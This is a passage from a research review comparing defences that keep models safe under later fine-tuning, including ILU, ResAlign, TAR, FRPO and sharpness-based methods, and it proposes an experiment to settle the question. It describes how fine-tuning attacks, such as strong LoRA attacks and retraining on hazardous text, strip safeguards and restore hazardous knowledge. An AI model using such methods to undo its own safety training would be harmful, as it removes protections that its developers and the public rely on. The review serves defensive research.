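Wang and colleagues, who built the unlearning penalty based on a harmless dataset, measured the direction more directly in a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared the weight change from ordinary unlearning with the change from later fine-tuning on a harmless task. The cosine between the two was −0.41, so fine-tuning was partly undoing the unlearning. A cosine of −1 would mean that fine-tuning moved the weights in exactly the opposite direction, while two random directions in a model of this size would have a cosine extremely close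 to zero. With their penalty, called ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), the cosine was 0.09.

If many harmless tasks move the weights in a similar direction, the developer has to anticipate that direction but not the particular tasks. Another of Wang and colleagues' results supports this. They trained one version of ILU with three datasets, then fine-tuned the model on those three tasks and on three others. It answered about 37% of hazardous questions correctly during fine-tuning on the familiar tasks and 35% on the unfamiliar ones, so anticipating a task brought no advantage on it. However, all six tasks were short English exercises, such as classifying news or solving school mathematics problems, so the unfamiliar tasks weren't very different from the familiar ones.

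A more basic limit of the formula is that it assumes small changes and fixed curvature. Springer and colleagues argue that both the curvature and the sensitive directions shift as the weights move. Guo and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned with ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions. It prevented much of the damage from 100 harmless examples, but attack success was still high after 5,000. ASAM could keep steering the model throughout fine-tuning, whereas a developer who flattens the loss before release can't control whether later training stays in the flat region.

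### ResAlign's gains came from variety

Li and colleagues added the parts of ResAlign one at a time to test how much each contributes. They then fine-tuned each version on harmless pictures from DreamBench++ and measured how often it produced inappropriate ones.

| Simulated fine-tuning during unlearning | Inappropriate pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7 |
| One fixed dataset and configuration | 18.3 |
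| Varied datasets | 3.2 |
| Varied datasets and settings | 1.9 |

Simulating a single kind of customer helped only a little. Varying the data removed another 15 points and left image quality about the same. The proposition about random changes can't easily explain this. If the direction of a change didn't matter, simulating one dataset should flatten the loss about as well as simulating many.

Varying the settings lowered the harm rate by only 1.4 points, but that was about two-fifths of what remained. Li and colleagues added varied settings last, so the table may understate how much they would help without varied data.

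The ablation compares narrow anticipation with broad anticipation. It doesn't test a flatness method in place of anticipation, or simulated customers drawn from usage records. Some of the gain from varied data may also come from the unsafe pictures in that data.

IMMA and Meta-Unlearning, which use fixed simulations of fine-tuning, also did worse than ResAlign. On the same test, 7.5% of pictures were inappropriate with IMMA and 11.3% with Meta-Unlearning, compared with 10.4% for AdvUnlearn, which simulates no fine-tuning. The methods differ in other ways, but these figures give little reason to think that a fixed simulation is reliably better than none.

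Simulating varied fine-tuning settings also helped ResAlign with settings slightly outside its list. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model with LoRA at ten times the highest learning rate they had simulated. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, 1.8% of its pictures were inappropriate, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% at learning rates from the list. With DiffusionDB, the figure was 5.9%, compared with 4.3% to 6.9%.

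### What one more attack did for TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for attacks on a language model. With only its initial safeguard, their model answered 61.6% of hazardous biology questions correctly on average after the 26 test attacks. Simulating attacks lowered this to 44.9%, and adding the attack that combined harmless and hazardous text to the simulations lowered it to 35.2%. The drop from that addition was much larger under that attack itself.

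The simulated attack only partly matched the one used in the test. In training, the attack lasted 64 steps and switched from harmless to hazardous text, on average about two-thirds of the way through. Tamirisa and colleagues describe a test attack that lasted 500 steps and used hazardous text for the first 40%, then harmless text. The defense still worked, even though the developer had predicted only the kinds of text in the attack and not their order or the attack's length.

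Differences in learning rate and fine-tuning method mattered more. TAR's simulations used full fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004. Some attacks succeeded at 0.000002, the only other rate tested and a tenth of the lower simulated one, so an attack with a lower learning rate can succeed where one with a higher rate fails. Attacks using LoRA, which the simulations left out, could also break the defence. ResAlign's list covered both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and a hundredfold range of learning rates. This may be why it held up better under new settings, though its test was also easier.

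Tamirisa and colleagues' results show that simulating attacks helps, and that adding a missing family of attacks to the simulation helps more. They don't show that simulation works better than a generic method given the same compute, because no version of the model was trained that way. The model with only the initial safeguard simply received no simulated fine-tuning.

### A defence tuned to a known attack

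Hossain and colleagues studied what happens when a developer knows the attack almost exactly. They also created a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, because several defences had been designed for weaker attacks than theirs.

For each base model, they ran 40 trials to find the weakened attack's most damaging settings. They then searched for the defence settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the defended model, which gave the attacker a chance to respond to the defence.

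Tuning helped against the weakened attack. Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced the model's capability less than the default settings did. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with default settings and by 8 when tuned. An accurate forecast can therefore improve both protection and usefulness.

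Harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case against the strong LoRA attack, with or without tuning. The developer had forecast the method correctly but underestimated the attacker's effort. A developer who chooses defence settings from a forecast of typical attackers should therefore not claim resistance to determined ones.

This experiment measures the value of tuning a defence to a known attack. It doesn't show whether tuning a generic method would have worked equally well, because Hossain and colleagues tuned only Booster and TAR. A fair comparison would also include 40 tuning trials for SAM or another generic method.

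### Generic methods and ordinary customers

Hossain and colleagues also tested CRL, a defence that separates the model's internal activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, without simulating fine-tuning. How much such a defence helps can depend on who adapts the model. After benign fine-tuning, a Llama model with CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but after malicious attacks both averaged 0.85. CRL had almost no effect on general ability before adaptation.

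The nine-point improvement, which also came from runs with deliberately harmful settings, would help a developer who minimises expected loss but not one worried about attackers. It is evidence that a generic method like CRL can help ordinary customers, but the comparison included only one CRL model, the one its inventors released, and no version trained against simulated customers.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, build generic robustness into reinforcement learning. Their method, FRPO, limits how much later fine-tuning may change the model's answers instead of limiting how far the weights may move. They measure the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. Training looks for a model π whose reward stays high for the worst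 model Q within an average distance ρ:

maximise over π [ minimum over Q of E_Q(r) ], where KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ

Here r is the reward for an answer, and E_Q(r) is the average reward when model Q is answering. A further penalty keeps π close to the model from before this training. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that they can replace the search for the worst Q with a score calculated from π's own answers:

−λ · log E_π(e^(−r/λ))

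A smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.95, while another earns 1 for 98% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Ordinary training ranks the second model higher because its average is 0.98. With λ = 0.2, FRPO scores the second model at only about 0.73 and the first still at 0.95, so it ranks the consistent model higher. The reasoning is that fine-tuning could easily make the rare bad answers common.

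FRPO still requires a forecast, but only of how far later training will move the model. Sabbaghi and colleagues sampled 48 combinations of dataset, method, learning rate and training length, and most moved the model by between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. Beyond 0.3, the model's helpfulness collapsed. Developers therefore have a basis for choosing a limit without seeing customer records, since customers who want a working model will rarely go further.

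Across those 48 settings, FRPO kept safety higher than GRPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method it is based on, and needed no extra computation. Models trained with either method learned school mathematics about equally well, so FRPO's advantage didn't come from resisting the customer's training. In one comparison after fine-tuning on school mathematics, FRPO also did better than GRPO combined with SAM. Flatness in a model's answers may therefore be more useful than flatness in its weights, although both methods are generic.

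The clearest figures are for mathematics rather than safety. After training on mathematics, models scored about 73% on a mathematics test. After further fine-tuning on code, they scored 42.3% with GRPO and 64.5% with the best version of FRPO, while their coding scores were almost identical.

The safety tests covered everyday instructions, school mathematics and training for helpfulness, but not malicious fine-tuning. FRPO may be weaker against malicious fine-tuning because it can learn only from answers the model produces during training. An answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in a small sample, but a few harmful examples may make it common. Sabbaghi and colleagues also report higher refusal rates for FRPO than for TAR after ordinary fine-tuning, but TAR was applied to a Llama model and FRPO to Mistral and Qwen models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the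 effect of the defence.

Generic methods may have their greatest advantage when the next change isn't fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that pretraining towards flatter regions reduced forgetting after fine-tuning and made models more robust to quantization and random noise in the weights. Random noise has no preferred direction, so this is the case where the formula favours flatness. Quantization errors may be closer to random noise than to the effects of training. But the paper studies forgetting in general, and a model can keep its general abilities through quantization while losing many of its refusals.

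### The closest direct comparison

Wang and colleagues also compared ordinary unlearning, latent adversarial training (LAT), TAR and ILU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same six harmless tasks. The table gives the share of hazardous questions answered correctly during fine-tuning, averaged over the tasks, and the time each defence took to train.

| Method | Hazardous questions (%) | Training time (minutes) |
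|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 71 | – |
| Ordinary unlearning | 39 | 15 |
| LAT | 36 | 21 |
| TAR | 30 | 7,442 |
| ILU | 30 | 118 |

TAR and ILU protected the model equally well, but ILU took about 1/63 of the time. The model learned the new tasks about equally well with all four methods. For ordinary customers, this is strong evidence against running long simulated attacks.

It is weaker evidence against anticipation, for two reasons. TAR was designed for attackers but tested on ordinary customers, so its forecast didn't match the test. And ILU isn't fully generic, because it uses a harmless dataset as a sample of what customers might do. LAT, which makes no such assumption, gave less protection, but it had less than a fifth of ILU's training time. We don't know how much protection LAT would have given with another 97 minutes of training.

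The order changed when Wang and colleagues attacked the protected models by retraining them on 60 examples of the hazardous text. With one unlearning method, the retrained models answered 64% of hazardous questions correctly when they had no further protection, 46% with ILU and 40% with SAM. With another unlearning method, the figures were 63%, 50% and 46%. SAM had an advantage because it flattens the loss on hazardous text, and the attacker trained on similar text. A method can therefore include an implicit forecast of how a model will be adapted, even if its developer never made one.

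### No study compares the two at equal cost

To test whether anticipation beats generic robustness, a study would need a forecast made from real usage records, a generic method to compare it with, and equal compute for both. None of the experiments here has all three.

| Experiment | Forecast from usage records | Generic method | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign's ablation | No | No | No |
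| TAR's ablation | No | No | No |
| Hossain and colleagues' tuned defences | No | No | No |
| FRPO against GRPO with SAM | No | Yes, both | Not shown |
| ILU, TAR and LAT | No | Yes, LAT | No |

ResAlign comes nearest to using records, but its DiffusionDB data cover requests for pictures, not fine-tuning jobs.

Chen and colleagues found that the dataset explains more of the variation in misalignment after fine-tuning than either the model or the type of failure does. This suggests that a good forecast of customers' data could be valuable. But they used their forecasts to remove risky training examples and did not test whether the same forecasts could help a developer decide what to simulate before release.

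### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment would train several protected versions of one model, each with the same total compute. A company that hosts fine-tuning could forecast future jobs from its records up to a fixed date, then test the versions on jobs submitted after that date.

| Version | How the developer spends the compute |
|---|---|
| Control | More ordinary safety training |
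| Generic | The best of several methods that need no list of adaptations |
| Broad list | Simulating every type on a hand-made list equally often |
| Records | Simulating the same types as often as past records suggest |
| Shuffled records | Simulating the same types, with the frequencies assigned at random |
| Later records | Simulating the same types as often as customers later used them |

Comparing the broad list with the generic version would show whether simulation is worth doing. Comparing past records with the broad list would show what usage data add. If the shuffled forecast did as well as the real one, accurate frequencies wouldn't matter. Developers couldn't use the version with later records in practice, because they wouldn't have those records in time, but it would show how much they could gain from a perfect forecast.

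The developer could not use merging, quantization, continued pretraining in another language or reinforcement learning with checked answers to train any version or to choose settings. These held-out families would stand in for changes that the records had missed. The researchers should also repeat the experiment on a smaller model with different families held out, since one unlucky choice of families could decide the result. Malicious fine-tuning needs a separate test, in which attackers know how each defence works and have the same budget against each.

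The methods should be compared at equal compute, counting failed runs and the search for good settings as well as the final training run. Otherwise, a complicated method can receive far more tuning than a simple one. The total should also include the work of collecting and sorting the records, although a company could spread that work over several models. Repeating the comparison with budgets of, for example, 2, 20 and 120 hours on the same hardware would be sensible, because simulation may be worthwhile only with a larger budget.

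The versions also need to be equally useful. Each method should produce several models, from lightly to heavily protected, so that researchers can compare models with the same general ability at release. During testing, researchers should fine-tune each model until it reaches the same accuracy on the customer's task. Otherwise, a model that learns slowly would look safer simply because it had changed less.

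For ordinary customers, the main measure would be the average attack success rate over later jobs, weighted by how much people use each adapted model. The average over the worst 10% of jobs would show whether a group of jobs has serious failures despite a good overall average. For held-out families and attackers, the researchers should report the worst result in each family separately.

The experiment is feasible on a small model. If the difference between two versions varies by about 10 percentage points from one job to the next, testing both on 200 jobs would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, small enough to detect an average difference of two points fairly reliably. The results of safety training also vary by chance, so each version should have at least five training runs. Testing six versions, with five training runs each, on 200 jobs would require 6,000 fine-tuning runs. At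 ten minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours on one processor, not counting the safety training.

### Results that would favour each side

The researchers should decide in advance what would count as a win. Let a be the records version's advantage over the generic one on known types of adaptation, in percentage points, and let b be its disadvantage on held-out families. If unseen types make up a share u of future adaptations, the forecast gives the lower expected loss when

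(1 − u) · a > u · b

If anticipation did two points better on the types it anticipated and u were 6%, it would be better overall unless it did more than 31 points worse on unseen types. If u were 20%, that limit would fall to 8 points. The same results could therefore favour anticipation for a stable hosted service and generic robustness for public weights.

The case for anticipation would be strong if the records version beat both the generic and shuffled versions on later jobs and stayed within that limit on held-out families. Generic robustness would be the better choice if the generic version matched the records version on later jobs and did better on the held-out families. For attackers, the developer should prefer whichever version has the lower worst result within the stated budget, even if its average is worse.

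A mixed outcome seems more likely than a clear win. ResAlign benefited from varied data, and ILU protected against both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. These results suggest that a rough sample of ordinary fine-tuning may provide most of the benefit. If so, the broad list might do as well as the records, and a developer could simulate customers without collecting detailed information about them.

Replaying old jobs would miss any changes customers make to their settings when a protected model learns differently. A host could measure these changes by randomly assigning new fine-tuning jobs to the generic and records versions, if both had passed the same safety tests and customers had agreed to take part. It could then compare the learning rates and training lengths customers chose, and the safety of the finished models.
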